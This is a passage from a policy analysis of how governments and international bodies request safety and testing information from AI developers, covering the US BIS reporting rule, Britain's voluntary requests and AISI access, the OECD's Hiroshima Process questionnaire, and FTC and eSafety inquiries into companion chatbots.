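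Its other main proposal was a confidential channel through which employees could write to BIS directly. A researcher who thought the company's report was misleading could say so without going through the managers who had approved it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a voluntary route for staff and outsiders. Of the changes commenters proposed, a direct channel would have helped BIS most in discovering false answers, because a company that omits a bad result from its report can also omit it from the raw data.

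### Is computing power a good way to choose whom to ask?

The best argument for using computing power is that a company can estimate it before the model exists, which is necessary if companies must report their plans. In April nobody can test a model that the company will train in September, but its engineers already know roughly how many operations they plan to use.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected to "static compute-based measures" and wanted BIS to select models by their performance. It noted that draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, assess risk by what a model can do. Performance is closer than compute to what the government cares about. But if the duty to report depends on performance, it can begin only after someone has tested the model, so a company could delay reporting by not testing.

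The think tank was right that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Suppose that every year, better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A model that took 1.2×10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 3×10^25 in 2026, so a company could build an equally dangerous model without reporting it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the rule, also pointed out that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing power.

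A survey threshold that is too low does less damage than one that is too high, because questioning the maker of a harmless model wastes a few hundred hours of the company's time, while missing a dangerous model means the survey has failed at its main task. However, BIS seems to have had raising the thresholds in mind, since it said that updating them might limit how many more companies had to report.

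Companies also need to count operations in the same way. SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to adopt a common method, and CCIA complained that the definition of a "training run" was unclear. The draft defines it as any process by which a model learns from data, including the fine-tuning that follows the main training. Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 operations for the main training and 4×10^25 for later stages. The company must report if these count as one run, because the total is 1.2×10^26, but not if they count as two.

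The threshold for clusters has a different weakness. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster needs a million seconds, or less than 12 days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The Future of Life Institute made this calculation and suggested that 10^19 might be a better limit, because a cluster of that size would need almost four months. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it, the same run would take about a month on the larger cluster and about nine and a half months on the smaller one.

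A company could therefore train a reportable model fairly quickly on a cluster just too small to report. It would still have to declare the training run, but if it didn't, BIS would have no report of the cluster to give it reason for suspicion. The Future of Life Institute wanted chip-makers to report large sales and data centres to report their chips, which would have given BIS evidence from someone other than the developer.

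Computing power works better as a first filter than as the only one. BIS combined it with performance in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule started with the same 10^26 threshold but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight models. For a survey, BIS could have used performance to add companies instead, by questioning every company above the threshold and any other company whose finished model did as well on the same tests.

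### What became of the rule

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had set no date for the rule to take effect. Bullock expected BIS to issue an amended version soon unless the next administration scrapped the plan. Donald Trump won the election in November and revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order telling his advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked order (CustomsMobile reproduces the text).

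BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. A tracker based on Federal Register data lists the proposal and the close of comments, but no final rule. A proposed rule has no legal force, so developers never had to follow the quarterly timetable.

BIS kept its power under section 705, but the revocation removed the instruction to use it on AI developers. The revoked order had also been the source of the rule's thresholds and four topics. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. If a law had required them, Trump could not have cancelled the requirement just by revoking an order. In June 2026 he signed an order on frontier models that relied on voluntary collaboration between developers and the government.

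## Britain's voluntary requests to AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, four months before BIS sent out its compulsory survey, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, invited leading AI developers to set out their safety policies, though no law obliged them to reply. She asked for the policies in time for an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that published answers on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government later added a reply from Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot. It did not say in either announcement whether any company had declined.

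Unlike BIS, the British government wanted the answers to be public. The UK government's *Policy updates* (2023), a page on the summit's website, linked to every company's reply under the same nine headings, so that anyone could compare them:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning what a company will do as its models become more powerful and more dangerous;
- model evaluations and red-teaming;
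- reporting on models and sharing information, including with governments;
- security, especially of model weights;
- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- identifiers for AI-generated material;
- research on the risks of AI;
- preventing and monitoring misuse;
- checks on training data.

Google DeepMind (2023) replied that the letter had covered seven areas, so the government seems to have lengthened or divided the list after writing to the companies. The government asked about policies, so a company could answer fully without giving any test results.

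On the day the replies appeared, the UK government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance with more ambitious ideas about what developers might share. Before a large training run, a developer could tell the authorities how much computing power it would use, which dangerous capabilities it expected and what tests it planned. It could send updates during training and report again before release, which BIS's proposed rule would not have required. But the government called the guidance a "potential menu" and told companies that none of it was mandatory.

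### What the companies wrote

Some replies did include test results. OpenAI (2023) reported that, before releasing GPT-4, it had asked outside experts to test whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction or hack computers, and whether it could copy itself. GPT-4 sometimes saved someone seeking such weapons several hours of research compared with a search engine. It could explain weaknesses in short pieces of software but was poor at writing code to exploit them, and early versions failed to copy themselves. These findings were informative, but OpenAI had already published much the same account in GPT-4's system card in March 2023.

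Meta (2023) dealt with weapons in one sentence. It wrote that it had tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". That sentence did not identify the testers or explain how hard they had tried or what Meta counted as marginal. Under the heading on monitoring misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to a section about user feedback and bug reports. Misuse was an awkward subject for Meta because people could download the weights of its Llama 2 model and run it where Meta could not see them.

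In its long reply, Google DeepMind disclosed that it was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, hacking, persuasion and self-replication. Its tests of language models already in use focused on harmful content and fairness. The company was under no legal pressure to disclose this gap and could easily have left it out. The reply also contained a good deal of advertising. For example, in the section on monitoring misuse, the company reported that its database of protein structures had potentially saved researchers trillions of dollars.

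### How the replies compared

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six replies with the government's guidance in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. They counted 42 recommended practices in the guidance and gave each company two points for every practice its reply clearly met, one for every practice it might have met, and none for the rest. The maximum score was 84.

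| Company | Score | Main weakness in its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Discussed users' data when the question was about all training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Had not yet published a policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published its policy on capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Made no commitment to outside audits or to telling governments more |
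| Meta | 48% | Little on securing model weights or monitoring misuse |

The small differences in this table mean very little. One point separates Google DeepMind from OpenAI, so changing one practice from "maybe" to "yes" would have made them equal. Because a "maybe" counts as half a "yes", the percentages also don't show the share of practices each company followed. A company that might have met all 42 practices would score 50%, the same as one that clearly met 21 and ignored the rest.

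The scores measure what companies wrote, and Anthropic lost points partly because it misunderstood a question. The companies may not have seen the final guidance before they replied, since the government published it on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also treated the 42 practices as "best practices", although the government said in its announcement that nobody had yet established any for frontier AI. Even so, the gap between Anthropic and Meta is too large to be just a result of how the replies were scored.

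The reviewers learned more from the practices that every company handled the same way. No company met the recommendations to let outsiders assess its training data or to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. None did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, even though they were answering a government request. All six met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", so it did not help tell them apart, and the reviewers suspected that it was too vague.

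### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

At the Bletchley summit, the government went from asking developers about their tests to planning its own. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten governments and the European Union agreed with leading developers that it was important to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. In its summary of the summit, the government called this an agreement to "state-led testing" before release.

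That description was generous, because the participants had expressed a "shared ambition" to work together, and no company had promised to hand over any particular model. The statement also gave each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries". This suited the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, better than Britain. Governments of countries that only used the models remained responsible for protecting their citizens but gained no right to examine the models.

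The companies made a more definite promise at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, listed by the UK government, agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. The deadline was the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, making twenty.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. The original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM and Samsung were not competing to build the most capable models, so their absence matters less than that of Mistral and Zhipu. The December count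 is a reasonable measure of the promise's effect without much help from the law, because California began requiring large developers to publish frameworks only in January 2026.

A company could keep its promise with a framework that said little about testing. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks committed the company to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities. Without such a commitment, a company can run a half-hearted test, get a reassuring result and still follow its own framework. Nine covered when or how often the company would run its tests, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Elon Musk's company xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

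It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated some frameworks as substantially implemented, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. The institute could not tell how far other frameworks had been put into practice. When it assessed nine companies again in 2026, only five completed its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral and xAI, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, were among the four that did not respond. The British request did better, perhaps because a minister hosting a summit has more influence than a non-profit.

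### The White House and AISI's access to new models

Besides reading what developers wrote, Britain could ask to test their models. It launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at Bletchley for this purpose and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its early work, the institute published results for four large language models and ran several tests before models were released.

AISI needs a developer's help to test a model well. The government's 2023 guidance recommended that developers give outside testers enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. Testers can then find out what a criminal might do with a stolen or modified copy. Ordinary customers get none of this, so AISI cannot get the same access by opening an account once the model is on sale.

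On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *Politico*'s sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarised the report and noted that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A senior US official gave the reason for the request as "they're American companies" and said it was the policy for every new frontier model. The United States has its own model-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also has voluntary agreements with developers.

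The official's reasoning was close to what governments had accepted at Bletchley, where each took responsibility for testing models developed in its own country. But the Bletchley statement also encouraged governments to work together, and AISI had typically tested American models before their release. If testing is delayed by even a few weeks and the model goes on sale in the meantime, British officials would learn about any dangerous capability only after the public, including criminals, could use it.

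The dispute seems to have been short. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters' account, which the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. Sharing models remained voluntary, so AISI's early access still depended on each company agreeing and on Washington not objecting.

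### What Parliament found missing

A month later, the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation was not enough. The committee praised AISI and acknowledged that such cooperation had made its work possible, but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or that a company discloses an incident. It also does not settle what happens if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

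The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several correspond to steps that the government, in its 2023 guidance, had invited companies to take.

| What the government suggested in October 2023 | What the committee found in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let independent experts test models, especially before release | No statutory powers for access to models |
| Let outsiders verify that the company follows its safety policy | No independent verification of safety claims |
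| Tell the authorities about remaining risks before release | No requirement for evidence of safety before release |
| Report incidents and near misses | No mandatory incident reporting |
| Be ready to pause development or release | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

The first three gaps affect how much the government can learn from developers' tests. With a right of access, AISI could run its own tests even if a company or a foreign government preferred it not to. Independent verification would let officials check claims like Meta's in 2023, which they had no means of checking at the time. Requiring evidence before release would go further than the section 705 survey, because a developer could not release a model until it had tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

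The committee thought new powers over developers would not be enough. It also called for a legal duty to prevent harm, rights and remedies for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety.

### The case for staying voluntary

Rishi Sunak's government, which made the 2023 request, defended its approach as "pro-innovation". It argued that the technology was changing quickly and that some of the practices in its own guidance might prove unworkable or undesirable. A law that fixed them in place could force companies to spend time on the wrong tests. Google DeepMind made a similar argument in its reply, warning that there were no agreed standard safety tests yet and that policies needed room to change as evidence accumulated.

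Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. In November 2026, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Labour government was therefore relying on voluntary cooperation for access to models, as the previous government had.

The argument about changing technology was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Google DeepMind was still writing its first tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had published a policy on capability scaling. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had safety frameworks. A law could also give AISI the right to examine models without specifying the tests, which AISI's scientists could choose and change as often as they liked.

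Another reason for caution is that companies may be more open with a laboratory that cannot punish them. An engineer who shows AISI an embarrassing result today need not worry that AISI will fine the company. If AISI became a regulator, the company's lawyers might want to approve everything the engineer shared. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving enforcement powers to another body, though companies would still worry about what AISI passed on to it.

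Britain's limited jurisdiction is a more serious difficulty. The committee noted that most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there later or not at all. The condition would also not work well for models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, because people in Britain can get copies without buying anything from the developer. AISI can download those models too, but only after their release.

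A legal right of access might still have helped in September 2026, because the White House made a request and, as far as is publicly known, did not issue an order. A company could have cited a legal duty to Britain when asked to withhold its model, an excuse that voluntary cooperation with AISI did not provide. If Washington had issued an order, the company would have had to choose between breaking one country's law and delaying its British launch.

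The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. The government normally has two months to respond to a select committee's report, which gives it until 18 January 2027.

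## The G7 questionnaire run by the OECD

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, opened a questionnaire for AI developers. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD publishes every answer in full. It accepts reports from organisations of any size and asks for a new one every year. Britain's request in 2023 was also voluntary, but Britain invited only leading developers and asked them to reply once.

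The OECD runs the questionnaire for the G7, a group of seven large democracies. After their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, these countries held talks called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which had produced a voluntary code of conduct by December. The code lists 11 things developers should do, such as looking for risks before release and publishing what their systems can and cannot do. The G7 uses the questionnaire to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* notes that "leading AI developers" informed its design, so companies had some influence over the questions they would later answer.

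### Thirty-nine questions

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Eight are about identifying risks, eight about managing them and keeping systems secure, five about publishing information, and eight about governance and incidents. Two are about labelling AI-generated material, four about safety research, and the last four about how companies' AI benefits the world.

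The questions on risk identification and testing are below, with the OECD's own words in quotation marks.

| Question | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1a | "How does your organization define and/or classify different types of risks", including unreasonable ones? |
| 1b | "What practices does your organization use to identify and evaluate risks" at each stage of a system's life? |
| 1c | "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage" |
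| 1d | "Does your organization use incident reports", including other organisations', to find risks? (Yes or no) |
| 1e | Are "risk evaluation metrics used and if yes, with what caveats?" Can a wide range of people report problems, and does the company reward them? |
| 1f | "Is external independent expertise leveraged" in assessing risks, and how? Can third parties report problems? |
| 1g | Does the company use or help to write "international technical standards or best practices" for assessing risks? |
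| 1h | "How does your organization collaborate with relevant stakeholders across sectors" on reducing risks? |
| 2b | "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" |
| 2c | "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" |
| 3a | Does the company publish reports on its systems, and do they include "results of red-teaming or other testing"? |

Only four of the 39 questions mention testing (1c, 2b, 2c and 3a), and none requires a company to report test results. Question 3a comes closest, but a company can answer it by saying that it publishes results elsewhere.

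The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* tells companies to leave out confidential data, so the form cannot reveal a result that a company wants to keep secret. In the same guide, the OECD estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours, about a hundredth of the 333 hours a year that BIS's proposed rule would have required from each of 15 companies.

### Who answered

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Several of the largest developers were missing from one or both rounds. The page counts in this table come from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

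| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes |
| Google | 28 pages | Apparently yes |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | 23 pages | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Organisations can take part only if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This seems to exclude Chinese developers, none of which has answered the questionnaire. Meta and xAI are eligible but have not taken part. There is no penalty for staying out, so the economists' argument that silence should count against a company is weak here.

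Many of the organisations that answered do not build frontier models. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported twice, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, reported in 2026. Which country chairs the G7 also seems to affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France was chair. Organisations from Japan, which started the process, submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025.

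Nine of the organisations from the 2025 round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by the end of November 2026. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* require a report at least every 12 months and warn that organisations may lose their listing if they miss the deadline. The nine old reports were still on the OECD's website.

### Three answers to the same question

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published their first reports on 15 April 2025, under the title *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. They answered question 1c, on how they test a system before it leaves development, in very different ways.

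OpenAI (2025) said that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They tested several versions of the model over several months, at different stages of its safety training. OpenAI did not report what they found and referred readers to the model's system card. GPT-4o was almost a year old when OpenAI wrote this. For its newer o1 model, OpenAI said that two outside organisations had run tests, but again referred readers to the system card for the findings.

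Microsoft (2025) described its testing at length but in general terms, and gave no results for any model in this answer. Its testers first attack a system by hand, then use software to try many variations of their attacks and other AI tools to measure how often harmful output appears. A team independent of the product developers tests the high-risk systems, while the developers generally test the rest themselves. Under question 1b, Microsoft said that it checks its AI graders against human ones, but it did not disclose how often they agree.

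Anthropic (2025) answered the question in one sentence, directing readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answered most of the other questions the same way, so its report was only one page longer than the shortest, which came from a German firm with fewer than ten employees. But a reader who followed the links might learn more about test results from Anthropic than from Microsoft's 60-page report, because Anthropic wrote that its public documents include red-teaming results.

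Links make it harder to compare a company's answers over time. Anthropic updates the hub whenever it releases a model, so someone who follows a link from the 2025 report may find a page that has changed since Anthropic submitted the report. A researcher would need an archived copy to find out what the company was telling the public in April 2025.

### What analysts could learn from the answers

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025. It covers the first 20 organisations and describes its findings as "preliminary insights". According to the press release (OECD, 2025), many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves.

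*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for future participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, goes through the answers question by question. The ministry reports that "many" organisations used red-teaming or similar exercises, that most answered yes to question 1d, and that some did not use outside experts. It gives no figures for these practices. Counting them would be difficult because an analyst would have to decide whether a sentence about "rigorous testing" counts as red-teaming, and whether a link counts as an answer.

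Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, which ranged from nine to 60 pages, and found that a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused on particular models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their products or work. Several organisations marked questions as "not applicable".

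These differences make comparison difficult even if every answer is true. If one company describes its general policy and another describes a single exercise, readers cannot tell which tested its model more thoroughly. Companies told the OECD that they had been unsure whether to write about their organisation or about particular systems. But some may not want closer comparison. Bogen and colleagues cite interviews with 11 participating organisations, in which University of Tokyo researchers heard objections to their own proposal to score or rank the reports.

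Organisations choose whether to take part, so their answers also do not represent the industry. The respondents may be unusually proud of their testing, or their government may have encouraged them to report. Changes in who responds can also produce a false trend from one year to the next. Suppose 25 organisations respond in 2025 and 20 of them, or 80%, do red-teaming. Sixteen of the 25 respond again in 2026, including 14 of the 20 that did red-teaming. All 16 now do it, but only eight of the 19 newcomers do. The share falls to 24 out of 35, or 69%, although no organisation has stopped red-teaming and two have started.

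According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the OECD confirms that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can ask for supporting information in private, and it can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its report. But without routine checks, it would probably depend on a journalist, researcher or employee to notice a problem.

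### How the wording shapes the answers

The OECD's wording explains much of what is missing from the reports. It asked companies to "describe how" they test, so OpenAI and Microsoft described procedures. Microsoft's response to 1c answers the question without giving any test results. The phrase "your organization" also encourages companies to write about general policy, whereas test results apply to a specific version of a model.

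Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to compare, but they may reveal very little. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all answered "yes" when the OECD asked whether they used incident reports. A company that reads one report a year could truthfully give the same answer as one with a full-time team studying them.

Question 1e worked better in one respect, because it asked companies for the "caveats" to their measurements. Microsoft replied that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings". OpenAI acknowledged that its risk scores might need rechecking as a system's behaviour changes. However, the OECD put two other questions in the same box, about ways of reporting problems and rewards for doing so, and much of each answer is about those.

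A more useful question would specify the danger, the model version and the test conditions. Microsoft could not then answer with a general account of red-teaming, and Anthropic could answer with a link only if it led to a specific set of results.

Such a question would take longer to answer, and some companies would probably refuse. It would also make no sense for a school or a metro operator that uses another company's model. Asking everyone the same questions made it hard for the OECD to ask frontier developers anything so specific.

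### A simpler form in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), the new form distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications and use AI systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human direction. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the seven sections remain, but some questions have changed and companies now choose from set answers as well as writing their own. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft took part in an informal task force that developed the new version.

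Set answers will be easier to count. But a tick beside "red-teaming" could mean that 100 outsiders attacked a model for months or that two employees tried it for an afternoon. The 2026 reports will also be harder to compare with those from 2025 where the questions have changed. The division by role could be more valuable, because the OECD can now ask model developers more demanding questions without discouraging everyone else.

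The OECD's main aim was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses, and a form that took hundreds of hours would deter many of them. In its press release, the OECD (2026) argues that published reports provide comparable information, build trust and spread good practices. For example, a small company with little experience of safety testing can read how OpenAI recruits red-teamers and borrow the idea. Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, also saw value in "standardizing some of the questions to ask", according to the news service MLex.

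Participation has grown, but mostly among organisations whose tests matter less to a government worried about dangerous capabilities. Of the 19 newcomers in 2026, Cohere is the only prominent developer of large language models. When version 2.0 was launched, some 57 organisations had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had published a 2026 report by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not.

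The argument about spreading good practice is more convincing. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the form had internal benefits for companies, and suggest that it may encourage those with less developed procedures to improve them. The Japanese guide also draws on the first round to suggest tests that newcomers might describe under question 1c, including stress tests, checks for bias and tests with unusual inputs. A company could use that list to improve its testing, but it could also copy the list into its report without running the tests, and the OECD would publish the report without checking it.

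## Orders to chatbot companies from US and Australian consumer regulators

In September and October 2025, two consumer regulators sent companies compulsory questions only about companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent orders to seven companies. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, served legal notices on four. The OECD's questionnaire, by contrast, is voluntary and has to suit respondents as different as OpenAI and a South Korean school.

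Both regulators mainly wanted to know how the companies protected children. eSafety published a summary of the answers about five months later. The FTC does not seem to have published any answers by early December 2026.

### What the FTC can ask without suspecting anyone

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to file written reports about how they do business. The FTC can use these orders for broad studies that are not tied to any enforcement case, so it does not need to suspect a company of breaking the law (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to a law firm's briefing, the FTC can enforce the orders in court, and a company that objects can petition to limit or quash its order (DLA Piper, 2025, *AI companion bots*).

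The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta, which owns Instagram, and xAI had not taken part in the OECD's voluntary exercise.

The FTC has published a blank copy of the order, which BIS did not do for its January 2024 survey. *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered demands. It defines companion products broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT, because people can use them for emotional support, advice or entertainment.

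Companies must describe how, before release, they "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" each product. For every assessment of possible harm, they must identify the version, the measurements and pass marks used, the testers' expertise and the job title of whoever approved the release. The order also covers monitoring after release, including "the results of any testing or evaluation" of safeguards. None of the OECD's 39 questions requires this much detail.

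The FTC requires the company to explain "why You did not implement any Mitigation Measure You considered or tested". For example, a company might have tried a time limit for teenagers, found that it reduced distress but also reduced their use of the app, and dropped it. The FTC would not learn about the time limit if it asked only about existing safeguards.

The order also demands all documents about safety concerns raised by employees. The Washington Times (2025) quotes FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak as worried by reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users. Employees' emails could contradict a company's reassuring answer, although the company itself still collects the emails.

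Each company had 45 days to respond. Within the first 14 days, it had to tell the FTC which questions it could not fully answer and who held the missing information. A company official had to swear to the finished report. The FTC promised to publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and to give ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. The Defense Production Act gives companies similar protection when they answer BIS.

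### A study that has yet to report

The 45 days ran out in late October 2025. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was "already arriving", which suggests that some were still sending material. He expected to publish a report "sometime next year".

A report in 2027 would be quick for the FTC, since Ferguson said these studies usually take about five years. He said he had chosen only a few companies so that the report would appear before the industry had changed completely. Even so, it would describe many chatbots that their developers had already replaced. Ferguson hoped the study would help Congress and the states write laws, but more than 35 states had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots by June 2026.

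He also said the study would inform the FTC's enforcement. The FTC could therefore look more closely at a company that admits under oath that it did no testing, even though the agency did not suspect the company of wrongdoing when the study began.

When the FTC is investigating possible violations, it has a separate power to issue civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that helps it gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and that each demand was more than 50 pages long. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Lawsuits are another way to obtain company records, and a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14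 October.

### Australia's notices

eSafety sent its notices on 16 October 2025 to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It used section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021, which allows it to demand a one-off report on how a service is meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. As eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains, another section allows it to demand reports at regular intervals.

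These notices did not depend on suspicion either. eSafety said that choosing the four companies did not in itself indicate how concerned it was about them. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* puts the penalty for ignoring a notice at up to A$825,000 a day. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, mention penalties of up to A$49.5 million, the figure that eSafety gives for breaches of its separate safety codes.

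The questions concerned child sexual abuse material, pornography, and material encouraging self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. eSafety asked how each company checked users' ages, how many people worked on safety, which AI models it used, whether it red-teamed them, and whether it checked users' prompts and the models' replies. The answers covered July to September 2025.

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, names each company and describes what it did and did not do.

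| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed every model in use | Yes | Yes | No, only some | No, only some |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5, including part-time engineers | None dedicated to it | None dedicated to it |
| Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked replies for new child abuse material | On all relevant models | Not on one model, which a partner hosted | Not on half of its models | Not on any model |

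None of the four had reliable age checks. Nomi had seven employees. When users repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material, it suspended them for seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate. Before Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether, some of their searches returned a notice that the law restricted the content, with the advice "Please use a VPN". A VPN can hide which country a user is in.

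Some of the companies then improved their safeguards. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed its chat function for under-18s, that Chai stopped offering free chats, and that Nomi promised better age checks. It also lists Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia among the changes that followed the notices. But according to its report, Chub AI withdrew on 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices, so they cannot have caused the withdrawal, though earlier contact with the regulator might have.

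It is also unclear how much the notices contributed to the other changes. New Australian codes requiring chatbots to protect children from pornography and self-harm material took effect on 9 March 2026. Chai told eSafety that it was not offering free access in Australia as of 8 March.

### Why "do you red-team?" is a weak question

All four companies told eSafety that they used red-teaming. When eSafety also asked about coverage of their models, two admitted to gaps. When it asked what they had changed as a result of the red-teaming, Chub AI said it had changed nothing. The four would have looked equally careful if eSafety had asked only whether they used red-teaming, as the OECD more or less did.

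A narrow question leaves a company less room for a flattering answer, and a false answer is easier to disprove. For example, a former employee would know whether the company had any safety staff, but whether its testing was "rigorous" is open to dispute.

eSafety has used the same approach with larger companies. In July 2026 it reported on how major platforms dealt with sexual extortion, in which criminals threaten to share intimate images. According to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026), many had declined to fix serious gaps in their use of language analysis, which can recognise the scripts these criminals often follow. A general question about user safety could easily have missed that.

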